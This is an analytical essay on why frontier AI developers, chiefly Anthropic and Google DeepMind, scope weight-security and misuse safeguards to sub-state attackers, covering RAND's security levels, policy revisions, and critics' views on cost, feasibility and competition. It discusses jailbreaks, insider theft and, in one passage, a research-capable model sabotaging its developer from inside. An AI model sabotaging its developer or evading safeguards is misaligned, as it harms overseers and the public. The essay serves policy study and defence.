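# Cost and feasibility arguments for limiting AI safeguards to sub-state attackers

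## What it means to leave state attackers out of AI safeguards

Companies that build the most capable AI models use safeguards to try to stop outsiders and employees from stealing the models, and customers from using them to do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. They design most of these safeguards to withstand sub-state attackers, such as lone novices, criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but not state attackers. State attackers are governments' own hacking or weapons programmes and the few groups with comparable resources and backing.

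Developers and outside commentators have defended that limit on several grounds. One is that nobody yet knows how to keep the best-resourced governments out. Another is that doing so would cost too much money or slow research too much. A third is that one careful company achieves little if its competitors carry on as before. A fourth, unrelated to cost, is that a government with its own weapons scientists may gain little from the model. People often conflate these claims, but they require different evidence, and a fact that undermines one can leave the others unaffected.

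### Theft and misuse

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called model weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. Training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US nonprofit research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief therefore avoids nearly all of the expense, as well as every restriction that the developer places on customers.

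Weight security covers the measures that stop such theft. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published its plans for these measures in October 2024. The plans require an employee who wants access to the weights to give a justification, use a hardware key and get a colleague's approval, and any access is temporary. They also include decoy files of fake weights to help detect intruders.

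Misuse safeguards cover the other route, in which someone gets dangerous help from a model through the developer's own product. Anthropic planned four layers of these safeguards. The company would vet customers who want looser limits. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, would scan requests and answers in real time and block the dangerous ones. Slower, more thorough checks would follow, and staff would quickly fix the safeguards whenever somebody found a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets around the restrictions.

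Weight security burdens the developer's own staff, who wait for approvals and work through restricted tools, and its higher levels also require special hardware and changes to data centres. Misuse safeguards use extra computing power and burden customers with delays and wrongly refused requests. To keep delays short, Anthropic designed its classifiers to score an answer while the model is still writing it, and proposed using small, cheap models for the first round of the slower checks. Because the two kinds of protection have different costs, a low measured cost for classifiers is not evidence that isolating a data centre is cheap, or vice versa.

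Theft also defeats misuse safeguards, because a stolen copy runs without the classifiers. Strong weight security does not hinder a government scientist who opens an ordinary account. RAND's study excluded misuse by people using the product, so its security levels cover only protection against theft.

### What a frontier safety framework does

Developers set out which safeguards a model should have in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to protections. These frameworks began as voluntary documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from 14 May of that year, requires ASL-3, a set of security and misuse safeguards that the company activated the same month, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological,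 radiological or nuclear weapons. If the company could not put the safeguards in place in time, it would use interim measures. If those fell short, it would withdraw the model or, as a last resort, delete the weights.

Anthropic left state attackers out at one level of safeguards but committed to including them at the next. It expected that a model able to substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme would need a stricter set of rules, called ASL-4, which it had not yet specified. A model that could dramatically accelerate AI development would need, at minimum, protection against theft by states.

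Anthropic has since changed that arrangement. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates unilateral commitments, which the company plans to carry out whatever its competitors do, from industry-wide recommendations, which it thinks all developers should follow. Securing model weights against state attackers is now one of the recommendations, while the company's own plans include research projects towards it.

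### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

"State-proof" is too vague a standard for estimating costs. RAND replaced it with five classes of attacker capacity, OC1 to OC5, and five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the class of attacker it should withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) used the same scale to study research know-how. The scale's resource figures are rough ceilings for a single operation.

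| Level | Matching attacker class | People, time and budget | Whom the level should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | One person with some training, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" |
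| SL4 | OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | "most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" |
| SL5 | OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, plus state infrastructure built over decades | "most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions" |

The classes describe operations, and one government can mount operations of several classes. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that only a handful of targets face OC5 operations. A developer's need for SL5 therefore depends on whether its weights are among the few things a major power wants most.

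The steps between levels are also uneven. The attacker's budget rises tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. At OC4 the attacker also gains things that money alone does not buy, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. An argument that "stopping states" costs too much may be right about SL5 and wrong about SL4, so it matters which level the speaker means. RAND is also less confident at the top of the scale. It writes that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that someone "could plausibly" claim this of a system at SL5.

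The budgets probably understate what a state brings to an attack. They count spending on a single operation, and RAND points out that a government that already has a stock of hacking tools pays little extra to reuse them. Of the 38 theft methods RAND catalogued, eight were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but within reach of OC4 or OC5. A developer that plans only for sub-state attackers does not need to defend against those eight.

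### Whom ASL-3 leaves out

The ASL-3 Security Standard in version 2.2 is the most explicit example, because Anthropic listed both the attackers the standard covers and those it excludes.

| | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| State programmes | Those using broad, untargeted techniques | Those that single out Anthropic, for example with a novel attack or a compromised insider |
| Groups outside government | Terrorists, organised cybercrime, criminal hackers, hacktivists, corporate spies | About ten groups with state-level resources or backing that can build novel attacks on unknown software flaws |
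| Employees | Those without access to the systems that process the weights | Those who have such access or can request it, and those whom a state has compromised |

For most purposes it is fair to describe ASL-3 as protection against sub-state attackers, but it also covers some state attacks. A government hacking unit is in scope when it uses the same attack against thousands of companies, and out of scope once it targets Anthropic specifically.

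The last row contains a larger one. RAND's OC3 class includes insiders with significant access, such as a senior member of the research team. ASL-3 excludes that person even if no government is involved, so it requires less protection against insiders than SL3 does. Version 2.2 introduced this wider exclusion; the previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's explanation, which does not mention cost, is that the danger from weapons help at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said a widely shared jailbreak would lead to this more readily than a theft would, and that few employees are in a position to steal the weights anyway.

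Anthropic drew up no such list for misuse. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard calls for tests showing that attackers "with realistic access levels and resources" are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently, but it doesn't specify which attackers are realistic. The company has since described the standard as mainly concerned with people of "relatively modest resources and expertise". But Anthropic also reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that in October 2026 it completed a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as the participants in its public reward programme. The work was partly meant to put the company in a position to stay ahead of state-sponsored teams that work full time on bypassing its safeguards.

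### Four reasons for an exclusion

A simple comparison helps to keep the reasons apart. Suppose that a safeguard lowers by Δp the probability that a state attacker gets hold of a model's dangerous help. Suppose also that with this help the state could do extra harm H, beyond what it could do anyway, and that the safeguard costs C. Then the safeguard is worth having when

Δp × H > C

with harm and cost in the same units. Nobody can fill in these numbers with much confidence, but each reason for leaving states out is a claim about a particular term.

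Infeasibility is the claim that Δp stays close to zero however much the developer spends. In 2024, RAND held a version of this view about SL5, but not about SL4. It called SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that companies would need help from the national security community. RAND did not think SL5 was impossible in principle, since it left any measure that needed novel research off its SL5 list. But SL5 still needed development work, for example on secure hardware specialised for running AI models. The claim therefore becomes outdated as that work gets done, and it may hold only for companies acting without government support.

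The best evidence that defending against states is infeasible would be a hired team with state-grade resources stealing the weights from the most secure system anyone can build. If the system withstood such a team, that would be strong evidence that defense is feasible. A lack of reported thefts would be only weak evidence of this because, as RAND notes, most advanced intruders stay undiscovered for years. For misuse safeguards, the corresponding test is whether a large, skilled team can keep finding jailbreaks faster than the developer fixes them.

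A developer that cites cost as its reason for leaving out state attackers accepts that the safeguard would work but objects to the expense and the slower research. RAND judged that SL4 requires sacrificing significantly more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. One SL4 measure is an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that copying the weights takes a long time. This limit may get in the way of daily work. Another is confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated even during use, so that the machine's operator cannot read it. This measure depends on suitable chips.

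Evidence on cost can be fairly direct, such as equipment prices, the share of staff who work on security, and the research time a team loses after the measures go in. For ASL-3, Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees on security and related work. More recently, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, largely to improve weight security and alignment. Whether the cost is too high also depends on what the developer can afford and how much harm the safeguard prevents. The cost objection would be much weaker if a developer reached SL4 and remained among the leaders, or if companies in another industry bore similar burdens and stayed in business.

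Competition can make even an affordable safeguard look pointless, for two reasons. The first is marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds given the models that others already offer. If a state can steal or use a similar model from a less careful company, H is small for the careful one. The second is that a careful developer could fall behind. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, similarly summarises the argument as saying that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. A framework can apply this reasoning through an escape clause, which lets the developer relax a safeguard if competitors do not match it.

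Whether the argument holds depends on how close competitors are, how well they guard their models, and whether they follow when one company moves first. Amodei describes the leading American developers as rarely more than a few months apart, which supports the point about marginal risk. That point fails for any model with a dangerous capability that no other model has. Anthropic accepts something close to this in its current policy, where it commits to delaying development as needed if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. The point about pace is harder to check because it depends on a forecast of how much good the careful developer would have done by staying ahead.

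Cost and competition overlap in practice, because lost research time hurts a company mostly when its competitors don't lose it too. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the developer would adopt the safeguard if every competitor did. A developer held back by competition would then adopt it, while one held back by cost would still decline.

The remaining reason is that the model would not help a state much. H is then small because of what the state can already do, and even a free safeguard would achieve little against it. Anthropic gave this reason for the exclusions in version 2.2, saying that further testing "should confirm" that the model would not meaningfully increase the excluded groups' ability to do harm. Because this reason does not depend on cost, the ASL-3 list does not show that Anthropic found state-level security too expensive. Trials could test the claim by comparing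 what experts of the kind a state employs can do with and without the model. A model that crossed the threshold for helping state weapons programmes would refute it.

Such evidence has to cover each kind of harm separately. A model that adds nothing to a state's biological weapons programme might still speed up the state's hacking, for which Anthropic had set no firm threshold in version 2.2. The argument also assumes that the state keeps the stolen weights to itself. If they leaked to people with far less expertise, the result would be the harm that ASL-3 exists to prevent.

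## What developers have said about cost and feasibility

Until 2026, Anthropic's stated reason for leaving state attackers out of its safeguards was low benefit, since it expected tests to confirm that its models would not help those attackers much. In February 2026, it cited competition and infeasibility instead. Google DeepMind has cited cost since 2024 and added competition in 2025.

### Anthropic until 2026

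Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability. It described the nearer levels in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely blank. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had recognised from the start that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. Its example was making a model highly robust against misuse, rather than theft, by state-level actors. It had hoped that by the time models reached those levels, governments would see the danger and help to coordinate.

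Anthropic was more confident in what it published at the time. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the safeguards required by its capability thresholds as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Those safeguards included ASL-4 security against theft by states, so Anthropic was calling measures achievable before it had defined them. Still, a reader in 2025 could fairly conclude that the company thought it was feasible to protect model weights from states and was prepared to pay for it.

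Anthropic mentioned cost in that policy only as a general principle. It wanted safeguards in proportion to risk, so that it could keep protections rigorous "without unnecessarily hindering progress" and save the strictest ones for the most dangerous models. This principle explains why the company had several levels of protection, but the company did not use it to explain why particular attackers were out of scope.

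Anthropic justified those exclusions on the grounds of low benefit, and it made a similar argument for AI research as for weapons. The AI research argument concerned a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In the changelog to its policy, Anthropic said that the danger from such a model generally did not depend on theft, because the danger was that the model might sabotage the company from inside.

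A footnote in Anthropic's policy also already made an exception for competition. GovAI traced how this exception widened. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, was much more permissive. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case it would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. GovAI concludes that all of the old commitments were therefore conditional in principle, although many readers thought they were binding.

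### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the old policy, the company had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now cited a "collective action problem", in which a careful company that paused alone could fall behind careless ones. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

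For two kinds of model, the company moved protection against state attackers into its industry-wide recommendations. It also listed what it would do on its own for each kind.

| What the model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help a moderately resourced team of experts to make chemical or biological weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use; send governments proposals for early detection and response | Security roughly at SL4, and safeguards that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably jailbreak |
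| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Research on unprecedented levels of security; logging and analysis of all critical development work; stronger internal searches for jailbreaks | The same protection, extended to users and thieves backed by top-tier states, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

The recommendations cover both theft and misuse, so Anthropic stopped promising protection against states for either. Unusually, they also say that developers should calibrate their security to the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Members of such a regime need not treat one another as threats. Coordination would therefore spread the burden evenly, and it could also reduce the security each company needs if a major power joined the regime.

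In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic said that it had put ASL-3 in place alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but that this might not be true at higher levels. It said the stronger safeguards in its old policy "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". To illustrate the difficulty, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible.

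That citation supports less than it seems to, because the standard Anthropic moved into its recommendations is roughly SL4, and RAND's judgement did not apply to SL4. SL5 has some relevance, since in 2025 Anthropic had expected that models able to dramatically accelerate AI research might need something stronger than ASL-4. But the announcement contains no estimate of what SL4 would take.

The phrase "impossible without collective action" also combines two reasons. One is the competition argument, that a company could take the time to reach SL4 without losing ground if its competitors slowed down as well. The other is that private developers cannot reach SL4 alone because they need governments to lend expertise that no company has. Anthropic did not say how much weight it put on each.

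In the announcement, Anthropic described the requirements as "very hard to meet unilaterally". GovAI paraphrased this, writing that Anthropic had concluded that meeting some of its commitments alone would be "prohibitively costly". That is a reasonable reading, but quoting it as the company's statement turns an argument mainly about competition into one about expense.

Anthropic gave two further reasons for the change. The first was that the US government had come to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. The second was that Anthropic's tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, partly because stronger models were available by the time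 such a study finished. Without clear evidence of danger, the company had a weak case for asking others to adopt costly safeguards. Anthropic said it could have avoided this difficulty by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

### What would make Anthropic do more

The new policy replaced the old escape clause with commitments that depend on what competitors do. Besides promising to delay if it has a clear lead, Anthropic made two other commitments. The first applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay its own models until it does. The second applies if a single competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard. Anthropic will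 make a significant effort to match it if it can do so at comparable or lower effort or cost, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

That proviso is an explicit but relative cost test. Anthropic would compare its own costs with what another company had already spent, and it did not name a sum that would be too much. A competitor that reached SL4 at an affordable cost would therefore put Anthropic under some pressure to follow.

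GovAI points out that Anthropic's policy now starts from a lower level of protection. The old policy started from a high level, which Anthropic could lower if other developers fell short. Under the new one, Anthropic raises its protection only if others do or if it has a clear lead. If every developer waits for the rest, the new rule leaves Anthropic's protection at the lower level, whereas the old rule could in theory have kept it high.

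Anthropic also requires itself to say openly when it relies on the marginal risk argument. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because other models already pose similar dangers, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and describe what it did to encourage regulation. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must explicitly approve the risk report. These requirements do not commit Anthropic to stronger security.

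Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, but never moved SL4 back into the company's own commitments. In version 3.1, from 2 April, it clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit. By version 3.4, from 8 July, it was stating that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where its policy did not require this. Version 3.2 gave the trust more power over outside reviews. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel weapons. A model now crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists. The wording on collective action stayed the same throughout.

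### Karnofsky's argument

In its announcement, Anthropic said little about why it could not simply do the work. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 according to GovAI, gave a fuller answer. He spoke for himself rather than the company, and was blunter about what protection against states would cost.

Karnofsky first argued that Anthropic might not have time to meet the requirements of the old policy. People generally understood it to require weights that state-backed attackers could not steal, and perhaps comparable resistance to jailbreaks, once a model could substantially help a state weapons programme or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without either pausing AI development, potentially for years,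 or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be much the same, for instance by releasing models only in very limited settings.

This is mostly a claim about lost speed, though it sounds like one about infeasibility. Karnofsky argued that a company could not build the protection by the deadline while continuing to develop AI at full speed, but not that it could never build it. He came closer to calling the protection infeasible when he discussed the best-resourced governments making the weights a top target. He thought the measures needed then would be extreme and, in the near term, incompatible with being a fast-moving AI company, so even in that case the company would be giving up speed.

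He thought a safety policy should reduce risk as much as it can for each unit of harm to the business. He was concerned about the effects of policies that impose large burdens for modest gains, and did not value the business for its own sake. Under such policies, he feared, safety-minded staff spend their time on compliance instead of more important work, while others follow the letter of a rule they think unreasonable and ignore its purpose. He expected people to eventually turn against safety policies altogether.

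Karnofsky expected the gains to be modest because other developers would carry on. Anthropic's official explanation described a collective action problem, which suggests that all the companies would prefer mutual restraint if they could arrange it. Karnofsky doubted this. He believed that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If he is right, a promise to match competitors' safeguards will do little to get those companies to hold back, and only regulation would. He also expected a pause to look like a false alarm, since Anthropic could not yet show outsiders convincing evidence of danger. Whether acting alone backfires in this way depends on how competitors respond, which a company can only predict.

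Karnofsky did say that slowing down might be a good idea if Anthropic could be sure the rest of the industry would behave similarly. He also said that even a pause by one company could be right in some future circumstances, but he objected to promising one in advance. His main reason is therefore competition. Delay would be a drawback in any case, but he finds it unacceptable because Anthropic would bear it alone.

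Apart from the four reasons, Karnofsky argued that the old policy made it harder to assess models and safeguards honestly. Finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic into a very damaging pause or slowdown. He felt enormous pressure to find that models fell short of the thresholds, or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

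This is a good argument for separating risk assessment from automatic penalties. It also counts against Anthropic's earlier reason for excluding state attackers. Anthropic relied on follow-up tests showing that models did not cross the next threshold, and the people who interpreted those tests knew how burdensome a different conclusion would be. Karnofsky's account does not show that they were wrong, but it gives outsiders a reason to want someone without that pressure to check the low-benefit claim.

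Karnofsky also described drawbacks other than expense. Work towards ASL-3 had concentrated on a few measures to protect weights, especially egress limits. He thought these limits were a fairly good bet, but worried that the company had neglected duller work that would protect it against many kinds of attack. An expensive defence of the weights against states could worsen this neglect, since the same security staff would have to build it.

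Karnofsky considered ASL-3 a partial success on misuse, and credited the policy for it. Making models resist jailbreaks on a few dangerous subjects had required many departments to cooperate. Engineers had to build classifiers into the product and keep them cheap to run, while others dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, judged requests for exemptions, and arranged for partner companies to use the same protections. Karnofsky was unsure whether the result was worth the effort. But he thought companies should set goals that were ambitious but achievable, as this one had proved to be. He did not think protection against states was close to achievable.

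### What the critics dispute

Some of Anthropic's critics agree with it about feasibility. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had argued for years that the company could not protect its weights from state-backed hackers without drastic measures. He said that attackers have had the advantage in computer security for decades and that practically no large IT project has withstood a determined state. He had predicted that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 commitments before it had to meet them.

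He complains that the company led people to believe otherwise. He says Anthropic employees repeatedly told him that they were aiming for security against state hacking programmes, were on track, and would pause if they failed. Many dismissed his doubts as a lack of expertise. He thinks this had consequences outside the company. Some people favoured a race to build advanced AI before China, and assumed that American developers would be able to stop China from stealing the result. He argues that some of them would have chosen a different strategy if they had known that nobody could promise this.

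An Anthropic researcher whom Habryka quoted replied that in 2023 he had been answering a narrower complaint, that the policy did not state when the company would pause. He said that the policy did state this and that the company had since changed it. He added that the original plan had always depended on such policies becoming regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely. He is right about the policy's text, but he does not answer Habryka's objection that outsiders can learn little about what the company will do from a commitment it can revise at any time.

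Habryka was also less impressed than Karnofsky by the misuse safeguards. He guessed that a serious attacker could get past any model's restrictions on a particular question with about ten hours of work, a trivial delay for anyone running a weapons project. He said he had not studied the matter for long, and he distinguished these narrow jailbreaks from universal ones, which work on many questions and had taken expert testers months to find. A state programme, however, would have the resources to find either kind.

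Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, criticised the narrower scope, starting with the insider exclusion that Anthropic had widened days before it activated ASL-3. He pointed out that nobody outside knew how many people the exclusion covered, and suspected that it could be a large share of the technical staff. Criminals commonly break into a company by taking over an employee's account, and he doubted that a standard that does not protect against the employee could protect well against criminals using that employee's access. On this view, an exclusion meant for unusual insiders also weakens protection against the sub-state attackers whom ASL-3 is supposed to stop.

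Greenblatt also rejected the claim that theft matters little for models that can do AI research. Such a model could speed up the work of whoever stole it, including a less careful company or a hostile government. ASL-3 also had to be adequate for every model up to the next threshold, which Anthropic had set at a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. A model just below that threshold might already be very valuable to a state, so he thought state-level security should begin one threshold earlier. The 2026 rewrite widened the gap he described, because crossing the upper threshold no longer commits Anthropic to state-level security.

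The timing made him suspect that Anthropic had lowered its standard because it could not meet the old one, though he also listed innocent explanations. But he thought the ASL-3 bar was defensible when the risk is help with weapons, considered most other developers' policies worse, and accepted that strong security can slow research. He and Anthropic disagree mainly about how much harm a state could do with the model, and a cheaper safeguard would not settle that.

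GovAI's researchers first reacted rather negatively to Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause, because this makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and honoured it, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the commitment but used the escape clause, it would have been tempted to understate the risk that its models added. The researchers preferred that it drop the commitment and explain why, and they credited it for keeping its existing safeguards and publishing more about its risks.

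GovAI was less convinced that Anthropic had followed its own reasoning through. It argued that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has. Anthropic could also have made more promises that do not depend on competitors, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. Many of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks had modelled theirs on Anthropic's, and GovAI fears that some will cite the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments without publishing more in return.

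### Google's "costs to innovation"

Google has been more direct about the downsides of stronger safeguards. When it launched its framework in May 2024, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that stronger weight security and misuse safeguards "may also slow down the rate of innovation" and make AI capabilities less widely accessible. They called it paramount to strike the best balance between risk and innovation.

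Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* described a top security level roughly equivalent to RAND's highest. People would generally have no access to the weights, and Google would train and run its most valuable models on dedicated hardware with confidential computing. Google left for later the decision about which capabilities would require which level. If a model approached a dangerous capability before the right safeguards were ready, Google would "put on hold further deployment or development" or take other steps to keep the model from reaching that capability without them.

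In the same document, Google said that how to technically achieve its highest level of protection against misuse was an open research problem. That level would give high confidence that nobody could reach a dangerous capability at all. Google made no comparable claim about the feasibility of its highest level of weight security.

Google DeepMind raised the issue of competition in February 2025, a year before Anthropic's rewrite. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) described security as a "collective-action problem", in which one developer's measures lose much of their value to society if the rest of the field does not adopt them. The company also began to recommend a security level for the whole field for each dangerous capability, and says that its own security may often exceed these levels.

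Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, published 17 April 2026) gives a reason for each recommendation. SL2+ is Google's own term for SL2 with additional measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government.

| What the model could do | Recommended level | Google's explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help attackers with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | The people who would gain most are unlikely to be capable of a theft at OC3 level | Low benefit |
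| Greatly help with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ | States might want the model, but automated defences and social adaptation would limit the harm | Low benefit weighed against cost |
| Manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale | SL2+ | Harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself | Low benefit weighed against cost |
| Substantially accelerate AI progress | SL3 | The acceleration would come from whole systems and workflows, so the weights alone matter less | Low benefit weighed against cost |
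| Fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams | SL4 | The danger justifies substantial costs, but the whole field must adopt the level | Competition |

The entry on cyberattacks is the clearest example of a developer considering protection against states and rejecting it as too costly. Google accepts that well-resourced states may want such a model, but judges that higher security "and the resulting costs to innovation, are likely not warranted", because defenders could adapt after a theft. In terms of the earlier inequality, Google claims that Δp × H is smaller than C, but does not estimate any of the three. Its conclusion also depends on defenders adapting quickly enough to prevent most of the harm.

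Google's explanation for weapons has a different weakness. Google concludes that moderate security is enough because the attackers who would gain most from the model are not the ones who could steal it. Like Anthropic's low-benefit argument, this assumes that a state that steals the weights will not share or leak them. Google itself notes that a leak of such weights could be highly damaging.

Google recommends "exceptional security" for models that could automate AI research, even though this may have "substantial innovation costs". But it says SL4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole", and it considers all its recommended levels to have limited social utility unless the entire field applies them. This argument, like any argument from marginal risk, is much weaker for the first company to automate its research.

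Google also has an escape clause, broader than Anthropic's old one. Under version 3.1, Google can treat a model's risk as acceptable without the recommended security if it judges the existing level adequate, for example because that level matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. It can also lower a recommendation if public models with weaker security are about as capable, or if it decides that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. If every developer used the first rule, each could cite the others' weak security to justify its own. Google's clause doesn't require the published analysis and board approval that Anthropic requires of itself before relying heavily on such comparisons.

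Google makes a similar comparison for misuse. When it assesses a release, it may consider whether another company already offers an equally dangerous model with less effective safeguards, in which case its own release is less likely to add much risk. This is the usual marginal risk argument. Google's argument that stronger protections would slow innovation too much covers only weight security, not misuse safeguards.

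### How far to trust the companies' account

Developers are best placed to know how much money and time security takes. They can see how long their researchers wait for approvals and which projects stopped while engineers rebuilt a data centre. They have no such advantage in predicting what competitors would do, and Anthropic now relies mostly on a claim about that. Developers also benefit if the public accepts that stronger safeguards are out of reach, because they then avoid the expense and delay.

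That interest can also lead a company to sound confident about security, if it wants to attract safety-minded employees and reassure governments. Habryka complains that Anthropic did this. The company said the safeguards were achievable, then warned nine months later that they might be impossible. It may have learned a great deal in that time, but it did not publish an account of what it had tried. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether its position changed because the engineering proved harder than expected or because the deadline was approaching.

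Statements that go against a company's interest deserve more weight. Examples include Karnofsky's description of the pressure on risk assessments and Anthropic's remark that ASL-3 came at reasonable cost, which undercuts any general claim that serious safeguards are unaffordable. Habryka had every reason to say that Anthropic was giving up too easily, so it also matters that he agreed with Karnofsky that the company could not have made its weights safe from states without drastic measures. But neither man offered a test or a costed design. They relied on general experience of computer security and on the short time available.

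In these policies, neither Anthropic nor Google estimates what SL4 or SL5 would cost. The closest figure is Anthropic's forecast that ASL-3 would require 5–10% of its staff. That forecast excluded computing costs and lost research time. The training delay that Amodei reported measures lost time more directly, but security was only one reason for it, and he did not link it to a security level.

Google has published no figure for the "costs to innovation" it cites. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) used that phrase about cyberattacks when it recommended only SL2, and Google kept the phrase when it raised the recommendation to SL2+ the following April. Google used it both times to explain why a higher level was not worthwhile. A minimum staffing or investment commitment like the one GovAI proposed would at least have given outsiders one number to check.

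## What security experts told RAND

Anthropic and Karnofsky both supported their case by quoting the judgement in RAND's 2024 study that SL5 is "currently not possible". Because the companies' policies give no cost estimates, much of the published case for infeasibility depends on this study. RAND based the study on expert opinion, and did not build a secure system or hire anyone to break into one.

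### How RAND collected the opinions

RAND interviewed 32 people, though its report's conclusion gives the number as 31. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight in senior security jobs and six in other senior roles. Another four had formerly worked at such companies. The rest were six government national security staff who specialised in information security, six prominent figures from the security industry, and two experts on insider threats. RAND also reviewed academic papers, government documents and reports of past attacks, mainly to support its statements.

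The experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each of the 38 theft methods in a single operation. A score of 1 meant a chance of up to 20%, and a score of 5 meant more than 80%. RAND then showed the experts its draft scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops to discuss them in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore describes each published score as a rough "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. It disregarded opinions that known attacks contradicted.

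RAND used these scores to help decide which defences each security level needs. It generally assigned a defence to the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1. For example, OC1 to OC3 score 1 for getting a spy hired, OC4 scores 3 and OC5 scores 5, so under this rule a defence aimed only at planted employees first becomes necessary at SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists over several rounds of comments, partly because a company needs spare layers of defence in case some fail.

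RAND asked the experts to imagine an attack on an average technology company with only SL1 protection, unless the method was a way around one particular defence. The scores therefore do not measure how well SL4 works, and RAND's claim that an SL4 system can likely stop OC4 operations is based on the experts' general judgement of a list of measures.

The cutoff is also fairly lenient towards attackers. A method with a 20% chance of success still scores 1, so the defences at that level may not account for it. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Such a success might be only one step towards stealing the weights, but RAND warns that repeated operations raise the overall odds.

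### What the study says about cost

RAND's published interview guide mentions cost only once, in a question about which measures the expert would most advocate after considering both the security benefits and costs such as lost productivity. The guide has no question about how much money or time a security level would take. RAND concluded that cost and effort rise significantly with each level and that some of the work may take years, but it gave no price for any level.

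RAND linked the lost productivity at SL4 to reducing the ways into a company's systems until staff can thoroughly check those that remain, often by hand. RAND would also have the company let its security team veto network, product and workplace decisions, and consistently put security ahead of speed and flexibility.

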